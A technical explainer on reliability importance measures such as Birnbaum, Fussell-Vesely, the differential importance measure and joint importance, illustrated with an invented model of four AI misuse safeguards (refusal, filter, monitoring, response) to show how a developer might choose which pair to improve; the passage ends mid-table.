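# Ranking several safeguards at once with differential and joint importance measures

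## Importance measures and the problem of several changes at once

An importance measure quantifies how much one part of a system contributes to the system's risk. Reliability engineers use several such measures, mainly for nuclear plants and spacecraft. A model of such a system can contain more than a thousand possible failures, too many to give equal attention. The analyst therefore calculates the measure for each part, ranks the parts, and spends the inspection, maintenance or redesign budget on the highest-ranked ones.

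Developers of AI systems have a similar allocation problem. They use several safeguards to stop people from causing harm with a model. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful outcome, such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, a filter that blocks dangerous text, or staff who close abusers' accounts. Developers don't have enough money or engineering time to make every safeguard as good as it could be, so they have to choose which ones to improve.

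Most importance measures vary one part and hold the others fixed, which suits a decision about one part. But when a developer improves two or three safeguards in the same release, the value of each improvement may depend on whether the others are also made. Ranking the parts individually can then lead the developer to choose the wrong set.

### Fault trees and the risk function

Engineers usually calculate importance from a fault tree, a diagram that starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) set out the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Fault Tree Handbook*. The basic rule in NASA's 2002 update, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, is to move back one small step at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, the first level of the tree includes only the two immediate causes,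 a blocked tap or no water reaching the tap, and not the water company. The steps end at the basic events, the smallest failures the analyst chooses to count.

Gates combine the events. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, while an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do. For two independent events with probabilities x and y, the OR gate has probability x + y − xy, where subtracting xy avoids counting cases in which both happen twice. The AND gate has probability xy. These formulas depend on independence. NASA points out that when the second input to an AND gate always occurs when the first does, the output has the same probability as the first input, so the extra barrier adds no protection.

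A cut set is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. The minimal cut sets therefore list the distinct ways the top event can occur. Replacing each gate in the tree with its formula gives the risk function, an equation for the probability Q of the top event in terms of the failure probabilities of the basic events.

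### Four safeguards against misuse

The following example is invented and its numbers are illustrative. A user tries to get harmful help from an AI model, and four things can fail:

- A: the model fails to refuse, with probability a = 0.2.
- B: a filter misses the harmful output, with probability b = 0.1.
- D: monitoring raises no flag on the account, with probability d = 0.9.
- R: nobody acts on a flag in time, with probability r = 0.9.

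D and R belong to a later stage, enforcement, in which the developer tries to catch the user before the harm is complete. Enforcement works only if monitoring raises a flag and somebody acts on it in time, so it fails if either D or R occurs. That is an OR gate, with probability 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99. The misuse succeeds only if the model fails to refuse, the filter misses the output and enforcement fails, which is an AND gate. Hence

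Q = ab(d + r − dr) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.0198.

About one attempt in fifty succeeds. There are two minimal cut sets, {A, B, D} and {A, B, R}. The formula treats all four events as independent, so R has to mean that the response team is unable to act in time, whether or not it receives a flag.

Analysts of nuclear plants often skip the subtraction in the OR formula and add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. According to NASA, this shortcut always errs on the high side and is accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1. Here each cut set has probability 0.018, so the shortcut would give 0.036, nearly double the true figure. A weak AI safeguard might fail nine times in ten, which pumps and valves seldom do. Some of the rules of thumb in the reliability literature depend on the shortcut.

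### Five measures for a single event

Here q is the failure probability of an event, Q(q = 1) is the risk if the event is certain, and Q(q = 0) is the risk if it is impossible.

Birnbaum importance, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is ∂Q/∂q = Q(q = 1) − Q(q = 0), the rate at which Q changes with one failure probability while the others stay fixed. The derivative equals the difference because Q is linear in each failure probability. Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the rest of the system is in a state where this one event decides the outcome. For monitoring, that requires the refusal and the filter both to have failed (0.02) and the response team to be ready (0.1), which gives 0.002 regardless of monitoring's own failure rate.

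Criticality importance is (∂Q/∂q) × (q/Q). It is the percentage change in Q for a one per cent change in q, so it includes the failure rate, which Birnbaum importance leaves out.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event occurs, divided by Q. It is the share of harmful outcomes in which the event belongs to a completed cut set.

Risk achievement worth (RAW) is Q(q = 1)/Q, the factor by which risk would grow if the safeguard were gone.

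Risk reduction worth (RRW) is Q/Q(q = 0), the factor by which risk would shrink if the safeguard were perfect.

| Basic event | Birnbaum | Criticality | Fussell-Vesely | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal fails | 0.099 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 | unbounded |
| B, filter misses | 0.198 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | unbounded |
| D, no flag | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.1 |
| R, no timely action | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.1 |

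Some entries are "unbounded" because a perfect refusal or a perfect filter would alone bring Q to zero. The refusal lets through twice as much as the filter does, so more depends on the filter, and its Birnbaum importance is twice the refusal's.

Readers who compare published rankings need to check the formulas behind them. Rausand warns in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability theory, that the literature does not define the measures consistently. Some writers subtract one from RAW and RRW. Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, inverts RRW to Q(q = 0)/Q. NASA allows RAW and RRW to be defined as differences as well as ratios, and the two differences add up to Birnbaum importance.

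Rausand also describes Fussell-Vesely and criticality importance as giving similar results, which is true when failure probabilities are small. For monitoring in the example, they differ by a factor of ten. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of successful misuse in which monitoring has failed, which is 91%. In nine out of ten of those cases, the response team would not have acted on a flag anyway. Criticality importance is the share of all successful misuse in which a flag would have prevented the harm, which is only 9%.

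The gap could change a decision. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the NRC, cites an application that puts a component in the "high" category if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, if its RAW exceeds 100, or if the two exceed 0.005 and 2 together. Monitoring passes the first test with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.91. An analyst who substituted its criticality importance of 0.09 would find that it fails all three. The committee thought such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary because other applications used different numbers and nobody knew how the choice related to the actual risk of core damage.

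### Which two safeguards to improve

Suppose engineers have proposed one improvement to each of the four safeguards, and the developer can afford two. The table gives each improvement's individual effect, which is the change in risk when only that safeguard changes.

| Proposed change | Failure probability now | After the change | New Q | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better refusal (A) | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.01386 | 30% |
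| Better filter (B) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01386 | 30% |
| Better monitoring (D) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0182 | 8.1% |
| Faster response (R) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0182 | 8.1% |

These percentages follow from the criticality column of the earlier table. Q is a linear function of each failure probability when the others are held fixed, so the individual effect equals the criticality importance times the proportional cut in the failure probability. Refusal failures have a criticality importance of 1.00 and fall by 30%, which reduces Q by 30%. Monitoring failures fall by eight ninths, but their criticality importance is 1/11 (rounded to 0.09), so Q falls by only 8.1%.

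Every measure above ranks the refusal and the filter ahead of monitoring and response, as do the individual effects, so these two are the obvious pair to improve. But the table doesn't establish that they are the best of the six possible pairs, because each percentage assumes that the other three safeguards stay as they are. Improving any two breaks that assumption, and the table doesn't show how much this changes the results or which pair it favours.

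### Why the importance of a group does not follow from its members

In the regulation of nuclear plants, operators wanted to use importance rankings to sort equipment by its significance for safety. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) examined this practice in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* and found "no simple relationship" between the importance of single components and the importance of a group of them. They therefore argued that some common measures are not realistic guides to how the overall risk responds when values in the model change. For example, engineers often use a single failure rate for many identical valves, so revising that rate changes the probabilities of a whole group of basic events at once.

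Perfect safeguards in the running example show most clearly why the effects of separate improvements cannot, in general, simply be added. Perfect monitoring alone would lower Q from 0.0198 to 0.018, a cut of 9.1%, and a perfect response alone would do the same. Adding these cuts gives about 18%, but the two together would reduce Q to zero, since enforcement would then catch everything. For the refusal and the filter, addition overstates the benefit, because perfecting either one would already remove all the risk. The improvements actually on offer stop well short of perfection, so these extremes do not settle which pair to buy.

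In an appendix to the 2011 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC cautioned that analysts using single-event measures could dismiss every element of a system even though the system as a whole has high importance. The danger for a regulator is that an operator could then relax the requirements on each element in turn, citing its low importance each time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had put this problem first in its 2000 list of the measures' limitations, because some decisions affect groups of components while analysts typically evaluate the measures one component at a time.

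Could one define the measures for groups directly? Up to a point. Haskin, Huang and colleagues (1994), in *Mean Importance Measures for Groups of Events in Fault Trees*, had already extended three measures to groups, among them the partial derivative. Borgonovo went through the standard measures one by one and found that they behave differently:

- RAW extends to a group if the analyst sets all its members to "failed" and recalculates the risk. In the example this gives 50 for the refusal and the filter together, against 5 and 10 singly, and 1.01 for monitoring and response together, exactly the value each has alone.
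- Fussell-Vesely importance extends to a group if the analyst counts every minimal cut set that contains any of its members. Borgonovo gives the rule that the members' values add up when they sit under the same OR gate. For monitoring and response that sum would be 1.82, an impossible share; the true figure is 1. The rule depends on overlaps small enough to ignore.
- Birnbaum and criticality importance do not extend in the same way, he argues, because a partial derivative describes the movement of one variable while the rest stand still.

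Adding Birnbaum values anyway can give impossible results. Borgonovo considers a component with three rare failure modes, any of which disables it. Each mode has a Birnbaum importance of almost 1, so the sum for two of them is almost 2. But Birnbaum importance in such a system is a probability and cannot exceed 1. His position is in some tension with that of Haskin and colleagues, who built a group measure from the group's contribution to the gradient, the full list of partial derivatives. The disagreement is partly about terminology. Neither the sum nor the gradient-based measure gives the effect of large simultaneous changes.

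Even the choice of group can mislead. The NRC describes a plant with two redundant divisions, each with its own front-line equipment and support system, such as a power supply. The plant can lose its protection when the support system fails in one division and the front-line equipment fails in the other. A measure based on total failure of the support system would miss this combination because half of that system still works.

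The NRC preferred to avoid the problem by recalculating the risk with the proposed changes in place. It accepted importance measures where operators could not estimate how a change would affect the equipment's failure probability, but it still expected them to show that they had dealt with the cumulative effect. A third revision has since replaced the 2011 text. In that revision's guidance on monitoring, the NRC staff's main concern is still the combined effect of changes across a large class of equipment.

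Recalculation is the better method when it is feasible. With four safeguards it takes a few minutes on paper, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 1,000 basic events has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. An alternative is to look for a whole set of elements that is necessary and sufficient for the required protection, instead of ranking single elements. Youngblood's *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases* (1998) compared this approach with the usual rankings, and some nuclear operators had adopted it by 2000. It suits a developer with a fixed safety target better than one with a fixed budget.

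### Two meanings of "joint importance"

The literature uses the phrase "joint importance" for two different quantities. Borgonovo (2006) uses it for the importance of a group of basic events, which is how much of the risk, or of a change in the risk, belongs to them together. Borgonovo (2022), in *Reliability Importance Measures*, also lists a "joint reliability importance", which he credits to Hong and Li (1993). This is the mixed derivative ∂²Q/∂q₁∂q₂, and it measures how the Birnbaum importance of one event changes as the failure probability of the other changes. Calling the first quantity "group importance" and keeping "joint importance" for the mixed derivative is less confusing.

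A group of safeguards can matter a great deal even if its members don't interact. Suppose half of all misuse attempts arrive through a chat website and half through a programming interface, and each route has its own filter and no other safeguard. If the filters fail with probabilities x and y, then Q = 0.5x + 0.5y. Together the filters account for all of the risk, but the mixed derivative is zero because improving the website's filter reduces Q by the same amount however well the other one works. In such a system the individual effects add up, and a developer could safely pick the two largest.

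The differential importance measure, which Borgonovo and Apostolakis proposed in 2001, gives group importance for small changes. The developer with four proposals and money for two should rank the six pairs by group importance, provided that it is calculated for changes of the size proposed. Joint importance indicates which pairs will do better or worse than the sum of their individual effects, and so which combinations are worth recalculating in full when a model is too large to try them all.

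## Dividing the effect of small changes with the differential importance measure

When several failure probabilities change slightly, the differential importance measure (DIM) divides the resulting change in risk among the basic events. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001) introduced it in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* for analysts judging proposals that affect several basic events at once, such as a new maintenance policy for a whole class of equipment. Cheok and colleagues had found the older measures inadequate for such proposals.

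### Definition and additivity

Let q₁, q₂, …, qₙ be the failure probabilities, and let them change by small amounts dq₁, dq₂, …, dqₙ. The resulting change in risk is the total differential:

dQ = (∂Q/∂q₁)dq₁ + (∂Q/∂q₂)dq₂ + … + (∂Q/∂qₙ)dqₙ

Each term is the Birnbaum importance of one event multiplied by the change in that event's failure probability. The DIM of event i is its own term divided by the sum of all the terms:

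DIMᵢ = (∂Q/∂qᵢ)dqᵢ / dQ

If only the events in a group change, all the other terms are zero, so the group's part of dQ is the sum of its members' terms. Dividing by dQ shows that the DIM of any group is the sum of its members' DIMs, a property called additivity. If the group contains every event in the model, the numerator equals the denominator, so the DIMs of all the events sum to one.

Additivity saves much computing. An analyst with 1,000 basic events needs 1,000 derivatives, and can then find the DIM of any of the 499,500 pairs by adding two numbers. Siriwardena's *Sensitivity Analysis of Deterministic and Stochastic Models* (2017) reports that Borgonovo and Apostolakis regard the DIM as the only additive measure among local measures built from normalised partial derivatives.

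Adding the Birnbaum values of two failure modes of one component gave almost 2, which is impossible for a probability. Under equal changes, the DIM adds the same derivatives, but the result is a share of the change in risk, which does not have to be a probability.

A safeguard's DIM can be negative or greater than one. Suppose the developer improves the refusal as proposed, from 0.2 to 0.14, but switches to a cheaper filter that misses 12% of harmful outputs instead of 10%. The refusal's term is 0.099 × (−0.06) = −0.00594 and the filter's is 0.198 × 0.02 = +0.00396. They sum to −0.00198, so the refusal has a DIM of 3 and the filter a DIM of −2. The improved refusal alone would achieve three times the net reduction, and the cheaper filter would undo two thirds of that. If the cheaper filter missed 13%, the two terms would cancel, dQ would be zero and the DIM would be undefined.

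The changes affect the shares only through their ratios, because a factor common to every dqᵢ cancels. The four proposals in the running example therefore have the same DIMs as they would if each were one hundredth of its size. The shares describe the first small step from the present failure probabilities towards the proposed ones.

### Components and shared parameters

A component often has several failure modes, each with its own basic event, and a manager may want one figure for the whole component. Borgonovo proves that the component's DIM is the sum of the DIMs of its basic events. Let q_C be the component's failure probability, which depends on the probabilities of events 1 to k. The component's term in the differential is (∂Q/∂q_C)dq_C, and the change dq_C is itself a sum:

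dq_C = (∂q_C/∂q₁)dq₁ + … + (∂q_C/∂q_k)dq_k

Substituting this sum gives terms of the form (∂Q/∂q_C)(∂q_C/∂qᵢ)dqᵢ. By the chain rule, the product of the two derivatives is ∂Q/∂qᵢ, so each term equals (∂Q/∂qᵢ)dqᵢ, the term for event i. Dividing by dQ completes the proof.

Enforcement is such a component in the example. It fails with probability e = d + r − dr, and ∂Q/∂e = ab = 0.02. Since ∂e/∂d = 1 − r = 0.1, the Birnbaum importance of monitoring is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. At one hundredth of the proposed size, the changes reduce the probabilities of monitoring and response failure by 0.008 each. To first order, e then falls by 0.0016, so enforcement's term in the differential is 0.02 × (−0.0016) = −0.000032. Monitoring and response contribute −0.000016 each.

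The proof holds only if the basic events affect the risk solely through this component. If a power supply serves two components, the chain through one of them captures only part of the power supply's effect.

Similar reasoning applies to a parameter that several basic events share, such as a single failure rate for many identical valves. The derivative of the risk with respect to that rate adds up its effects through all the valves. Borgonovo and Apostolakis designed the DIM for parameters as well as basic events, so an analyst can calculate the importance of the failure rate directly.

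### Choosing the sizes of the changes

Before calculating a DIM, the analyst has to decide how much each failure probability changes relative to the others. People who rank events with the older measures make the same decision, often without noticing. Borgonovo shows this with two special cases.

If every failure probability changes by the same absolute amount, the common dq cancels and an event's DIM is its Birnbaum importance divided by the sum of all the Birnbaum importances, so DIM gives the same ranking as Birnbaum importance. If every failure probability changes by the same proportion, each dqᵢ is a constant times qᵢ, and the constant cancels. Dividing the numerator and denominator by Q then gives the DIM as the event's criticality importance divided by the sum of all the criticality importances, so the ranking is the same as for criticality importance.

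For the four safeguards, whose numbers are invented, the Birnbaum importances sum to 0.301 and the criticality importances to 2.18. The developer's proposals fit neither assumption. Without the minus signs, their terms are 0.00594 each for the refusal and the filter and 0.0016 each for monitoring and response, which sum to 0.01508.

| Basic event | DIM, equal absolute changes | DIM, equal proportional changes | DIM, proposed changes |
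|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal fails | 0.329 | 0.458 | 0.394 |
| B, filter misses | 0.658 | 0.458 | 0.394 |
| D, no flag | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.106 |
| R, no timely action | 0.007 | 0.042 | 0.106 |

Equal absolute changes suit this example badly. They treat cutting the filter's miss rate from 10% to 9% as comparable to cutting monitoring's from 90% to 89%, although the first removes a tenth of the failures and the second only a ninetieth. Equal proportional changes are more reasonable, but they still understate how much the developer can improve enforcement. The proposals would remove eight ninths of the failures in monitoring and response, but only 30% of those in the refusal and the filter. With these figures, monitoring's share is two and a half times as large as under equal proportional changes.

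The proposed changes are the right ones here because the developer is choosing among these four projects and can afford any two. If the projects had different prices, the analyst could instead set each dq to the reduction that a fixed sum would buy.

The assumption of equal absolute changes doesn't work when the inputs have different units. For example, a developer may prefer to estimate successful misuses per year, which is Q multiplied by the number of attempts per year. Equal absolute changes would then compare one more attempt per year with a one-unit rise in a probability, which is meaningless. Borgonovo makes the same point about nuclear models, which mix the frequencies of initiating events with the probabilities of basic events. Proportional changes avoid this problem because a percentage has no unit.

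Equal proportional changes have a different problem, because a proportion depends on whether the analyst counts failures or successes. Suppose the analyst describes the safeguards by their success rates, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and raises each by the same percentage. The DIMs become 0.307 for the refusal, 0.691 for the filter and less than 0.001 for each of the other two. The refusal and the filter are no longer tied, although the system is the same. Equal absolute changes do not have this problem, since a fall of 0.01 in the failure rate is a rise of 0.01 in the success rate.

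### Getting the shares from measures already calculated

Risk software often prints Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth (RAW) but no derivatives. Borgonovo gives formulas that convert each measure to the DIM without rerunning the model.

Borgonovo derives the conversion from Fussell-Vesely importance for models in which the risk equals a constant times the event's probability, plus terms that do not contain the event. Fussell-Vesely importance then gives the same ranking as criticality importance, and therefore as the DIM under equal proportional changes. But the constant times the event's probability must also equal the probability of the minimal cut sets that contain the event, which is true only when the analyst adds up the cut sets' probabilities and can ignore overlaps between the sets. When the overlaps are large, the rankings can differ.

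In the example, dividing the Fussell-Vesely values (1, 1, 0.91 and 0.91) by their sum happens to preserve the order but gives the wrong shares. Monitoring gets a DIM of 0.238, when the correct figure for equal proportional changes is 0.042.

RAW is a safer starting point if the events are independent. Q is linear in each failure probability, so raising q to 1 adds (1 − q) times the Birnbaum importance to the risk. The Birnbaum importance therefore equals Q(RAW − 1)/(1 − q). For the refusal, this gives the exact value, 0.0198 × 4/0.8 = 0.099, and the formula works equally well for monitoring. An analyst who knows every event's RAW and failure probability can then calculate the DIM for any set of changes.

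### Twenty basic events under two assumptions

In 2007, Borgonovo published an illustration of how much the rankings can differ between the two standard assumptions, using 20 basic events from a nuclear plant model that has more than 1,000. He took their criticality importances from Epstein and Rauzy, who had solved the model in two ways. One was the usual combination of fault trees and event trees, which takes shortcuts when adding up cut sets. The other was a binary decision diagram, which encodes the system's logic and avoids those shortcuts.

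He compared the rankings using Savage scores, which give more weight to the top of a list than to the bottom. An event ranked k-th out of 20 scores 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/20, so first place scores 3.6, second place 2.6 and last place 0.05. The correlation between the scores under equal proportional changes and those under equal absolute changes was −0.32, so events that ranked high under one tended to rank low under the other. The event in first place under proportional changes dropped to seventh under absolute changes, and the event in fifteenth place rose to first.

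The figure of −0.32 rests on fictitious failure probabilities, so it is not evidence about real plants. Converting criticality importance to Birnbaum importance requires the failure probability of each event. Epstein and Rauzy had not published these, and Borgonovo states in a footnote that he made up values. His values are not very plausible, because they lead to Birnbaum importances between 3.3 and 143, while a Birnbaum importance that is a probability cannot exceed 1. Such a reversal can still happen, because Birnbaum importance is criticality importance multiplied by Q/q, and a very small q can move an event from the bottom of one list to the top of the other.

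Borgonovo also split the events into even-numbered and odd-numbered groups and added up the shares in each. Under equal proportional changes, the odd group had the larger total with both solution methods. Under equal absolute changes, the even group led by 0.51 to 0.49 with the binary decision diagram, but the odd group led by 0.58 to 0.42 with the fault trees and event trees.

That second margin appears to be an error in the 2006 working paper. The individual shares it lists for fault trees and event trees sum to 0.84 instead of 1, apparently because Borgonovo divided them by the total from the other method. With the correct total, the odd group leads by only 0.503 to 0.497. The order still reverses, but both margins are so small that a manager would have little reason to prefer either group.

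### Simulation models

A formula such as Q = ab(d + r − dr) makes the derivatives easy to find. Many systems are too complicated for such a formula, so analysts use a computer to simulate random failures thousands of times and record how often harm follows. Marseguerra and Zio (2004), in *Monte Carlo estimation of the differential importance measure*, obtained the derivatives from such a simulation with little extra computation. They adapted a method from the study of particle transport and applied it to the protection system of a nuclear reactor.

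*Which parameters are important?* (Antoniano-Villalobos, Borgonovo and Siriwardena, 2018) presents a general version, the stochastic differential importance measure, which replaces Q with the simulation's expected output and the failure probabilities with the parameters of the random inputs. The definition is otherwise the same, so the proof of additivity still applies.

One of their examples is a system of two components whose lifetimes follow Weibull distributions, which engineers often use to model times to failure. Each component has a scale parameter, measured in units of time, and a shape parameter, which has no unit. The expected life of the system is more sensitive to the scale of component 1 than to that of component 2 (derivatives of 0.521 and 0.106), but less sensitive to its shape (0.028 and 0.096), so the derivatives alone do not show which component matters more. If all the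 parameters change by the same proportion, the DIMs of component 1's two parameters sum to 0.61 and those of component 2's to 0.39.

Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues estimate every derivative from a single set of runs. This avoids changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the whole simulation, which is slow when there are hundreds of parameters. For each run, they calculate a score for each parameter, which is the derivative of the logarithm of that run's probability with respect to that parameter. They then multiply each run's output by its score, and the average of these products converges to the derivative.

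For a safeguard with failure probability q, the score is 1/q in runs where it fails and −1/(1 − q) in runs where it works. In the example, monitoring fails and harm follows in 1.8% of attempts, which contributes 0.018/0.9 = 0.02. In another 0.18%, monitoring works but the response team does not act, so harm still follows, which contributes −0.0018/0.1 = −0.018. The sum, 0.002, is the Birnbaum importance of monitoring.

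A small difference between two larger numbers is hard to estimate precisely. Reducing the standard error of a derivative to a tenth of the derivative's value takes about 5,000 simulated attempts for the refusal and about five million for monitoring. One set of runs can supply all the derivatives, but it has to be large enough for the least influential safeguard the developer cares about.

Borgonovo and Smith (2025), in *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, estimate a component's Birnbaum importance by counting how often the system fails in runs where the component has failed and comparing that with how often it fails in the other runs. For a system of two pumps and two valves, 500,000 runs gave Birnbaum importances within 3% of the exact values. The usual alternative is to run a separate simulation for each state of each component, which would take 10 million runs for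 ten components with two states each, according to Smith and Borgonovo's *Obtaining System- and Component-Level Insights from Importance Measures*. Neither work calculates the DIM, but an analyst can calculate it by multiplying each estimated Birnbaum importance by the planned change for that component and dividing by the sum of these products.

The largest application by Antoniano-Villalobos and colleagues is a model of a loss-of-coolant accident at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, with 44 basic events and 31 uncertain inputs. When they assumed that the inputs were independent, the means of the input distributions had practically all the importance, so an analyst who made that assumption would have studied only the means. When they set every correlation between inputs to 0.75, the shares were 0.46 for the means, −0.75 for the variances and 1.29 for the correlations.

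These results need some caution because the paper also reports a share of 0.37 for the correlations when all of them are zero, supposedly under proportional changes. A proportional change to a correlation of zero is zero, so by the paper's formula the share should be zero too. Either the calculation used another assumption about the changes or it contains an error.

### The limits of a linear measure

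The DIM uses derivatives evaluated at the present failure probabilities. If the response team's present failure rate were one half instead of nine in ten, and the developer kept the same four targets, monitoring's DIM would rise from 0.106 to 0.396 and overtake those of the refusal and the filter, which would each be 0.282. Developers seldom know this rate precisely, so the ranking may depend on a guess.

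Siriwardena's remedy is to calculate the DIM at many points drawn at random from the range the analyst considers plausible, and to average the results. The average remains additive, and the analyst can combine several experts' distributions instead of choosing one. But each DIM in the average still describes only the effect of small changes.

The differential importance measure is additive because the total differential is linear, with a separate term for each event. It has no terms for combinations of events, so it leaves out their interactions. Zio and Podofillini (2006), in *Accounting for components interactions in the differential importance measure*, added terms for interactions between pairs, which come from the mixed derivatives, and found that the ranking can change. Borgonovo (2010) points out in *The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* that their version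 is no longer additive, because an interaction between two events enters the share of both and is counted twice when the shares are added.

For the developer with money for two improvements, the DIM is 0.788 for the refusal and the filter together, 0.212 for monitoring and response, and 0.500 for each of the four mixed pairs. This supports the obvious choice, the refusal and the filter, but not independently of the proposals' individual effects. Q is linear in each failure probability, so each term in the differential equals the individual effect of that proposal, even at full size, and ranking pairs by the DIM is the same as ranking them by the sum of those effects.

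The error in that addition depends on the size of the changes. At a tenth of the proposed size, the differential overstates the combined benefit of the refusal and the filter by 1.5%. For monitoring and response, it gives a cut in risk of 0.00032, while the actual cut is 0.000448, which is 40% larger. The error is proportional to the product of the two changes, so it grows with the square of their size, while the differential grows in proportion to their size. At the full proposed size, the error is therefore ten times as large relative to the differential.

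## Finding which safeguards substitute for or need each other

Joint importance, the mixed second derivative of the risk function, measures the interaction that the DIM leaves out:

J₁₂ = ∂²Q/∂q₁∂q₂

The joint importance of two events is the rate at which one event's Birnbaum importance changes with the other's failure probability. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so monitoring and the response team affect each other's importance equally.

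Monitoring's Birnbaum importance in the running example is ab(1 − r), where r is the response team's failure probability. Differentiating with respect to r gives their joint importance, −ab = −0.02. If the developer cuts r from 0.9 to 0.1, monitoring's Birnbaum importance rises from 0.002 to 0.018. The filter's Birnbaum importance is a × 0.99, so its joint importance with the refusal is +0.99. A better refusal lowers the filter's Birnbaum importance, in this case from 0.198 to 0.139.

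### Four evaluations of the model

An analyst can also find joint importance without differentiating anything. Q is linear in each failure probability, so when all the other probabilities stay fixed it has the form

Q = α + βq₁ + γq₂ + δq₁q₂

Differentiating with respect to both variables leaves only δ, which is therefore the joint importance. Write Q(1,1) for the risk if both events are certain, Q(1,0) for the risk if the first is certain and the second impossible, and so on. Then Q(1,1) = α + β + γ + δ, Q(1,0) = α + β, Q(0,1) = α + γ and Q(0,0) = α. Subtracting the middle two from the first and adding back the last isolates δ:

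J₁₂ = Q(1,1) − Q(1,0) − Q(0,1) + Q(0,0)

| Pair | Both fail | Only the first fails | Only the second fails | Neither fails | Joint importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.99 |
| D and R | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |

When no safeguard can make things worse by working, joint importance is the probability that both failures in a pair are necessary for harm minus the probability that either alone is sufficient. This is because the sum of the formula's four terms depends on the state of the other safeguards on a given attempt. The terms sum to +1 in states where harm follows only if both safeguards in the pair fail, to −1 where either failure alone is enough, and to zero in all other states. For the refusal and the filter, both failures are necessary whenever enforcement fails, which is 99% of the time. For monitoring and response, either failure is sufficient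 when the refusal and the filter have both failed, which is 2% of the time.

Hong and Lie introduced the measure in *Joint reliability-importance of two edges in an undirected network* (1993), for networks that must keep a source connected to a terminal. They defined one version for reliability and another for failure, and showed that in some special cases an analyst can tell the sign without calculating the value. According to Borgonovo, Armstrong proved the four-evaluation formula in 1995. In *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature* (2017), Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi wrote the four terms as conditional probabilities, a form that also covers components whose failures depend on one another.

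### What the sign means

Suppose the developer reduces two failure probabilities by c₁ and c₂. Substituting the reductions into the expression for Q gives the exact cut in risk, where B₁ and B₂ are the Birnbaum importances before the change:

Cut in risk = B₁c₁ + B₂c₂ − J₁₂c₁c₂

The first two terms are the effects of each improvement alone. If joint importance is positive, the last term reduces the total, so the two improvements are substitutes. If joint importance is negative, the last term increases the total, so they are complements.

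Layers that must all fail before harm occurs, such as the refusal and the filter, have positive joint importance. Improving both is partly redundant, because some of the attempts that the second improvement would stop are already stopped by the first. Links that must all work, such as monitoring and response, have negative joint importance. Neither is useful alone, because the response team needs flags to act on and a flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it.

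These signs apply to a model of risk written in failure probabilities. Much of the literature instead writes the reliability of the system, R = 1 − Q, in terms of success probabilities, p = 1 − q, and the signs for pairs are then the opposite. The conversion has two parts:

- Differentiating with respect to p instead of q changes the sign once for each variable. For a pair, the two changes cancel.
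- Replacing Q with 1 − Q changes the sign once more, and nothing cancels this change.

The reversal therefore comes from measuring reliability instead of risk. An analyst who describes the safeguards by their success rates but still calculates the probability of harm gets the same signs as before.

Published definitions mostly use the reliability form. Eryilmaz and colleagues report that Hagstrom called two components complements if their joint reliability importance is non-negative and substitutes if it is non-positive, so a pair with a value of zero counts as both. Armstrong called the positive case "synergy" and the negative case "diminishing returns". In *Joint reliability importance of series-parallel systems*, Dewan and Jain studied chains in which some links consist of several parallel components, any one of which is enough for the link to work. They found that every pair has non-negative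 joint importance except pairs of parallel components in the same link. A reader who applied the rule for failure probabilities to these results would swap substitutes and complements.

Words like "substitute" and "reinforce" can mislead even when the sign of the joint importance is right, because the correct word depends on whether the safeguards are getting better or worse. Borgonovo describes a system that fails only if all three of its components fail, and writes that its positive joint importances mean "failures reinforce each other". Improvements to those components are still substitutes. The refusal and the filter show both effects. Doubling either failure probability adds 100% to the risk, but doubling both adds 300%. Halving either removes 50% of the risk, but halving both removes only 75%. Adding up the separate estimates would therefore understate the harm a developer should expect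 from cutting the budgets of two layers, and overstate the benefit of improving both.

Whether two safeguards are substitutes or complements can depend on a third. Suppose three filters vote on each output, and a harmful one gets through if at least two of them miss it. If the third filter catches the output, both of the others must miss it for harm to follow. If the third misses it, one more miss is enough. The joint importance of the first two is therefore (1 − q₃) − q₃ = 1 − 2q₃, where q₃ is the third filter's miss rate. They are substitutes if the third filter misses less than half of harmful outputs and complements if it misses more. At exactly half, their joint importance is zero. Engineers call such voting arrangements k-out-of-n systems, and they are a standard subject in this literature. *Joint reliability importance of k-out-of-n systems* (2002) takes the sign of joint importance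 as the type of interaction and the size as its degree.

### Why a small joint importance can matter more than a large one

The joint importance of monitoring and response is one fiftieth that of the refusal and the filter. But the cut in risk depends on joint importance multiplied by both changes, and the proposed changes to monitoring and response are much larger. The table below applies the formula to the proposals in the running example, whose numbers are illustrative.

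| Pair | Joint importance | Product of the two reductions | Effect of the interaction on the cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.99 | 0.06 × 0.03 = 0.0018 | −0.00178 |
| A and D, or A and R | +0.01 | 0.06 × 0.8 = 0.048 | −0.00048 |
| B and D, or B and R | +0.02 | 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 | −0.00048 |
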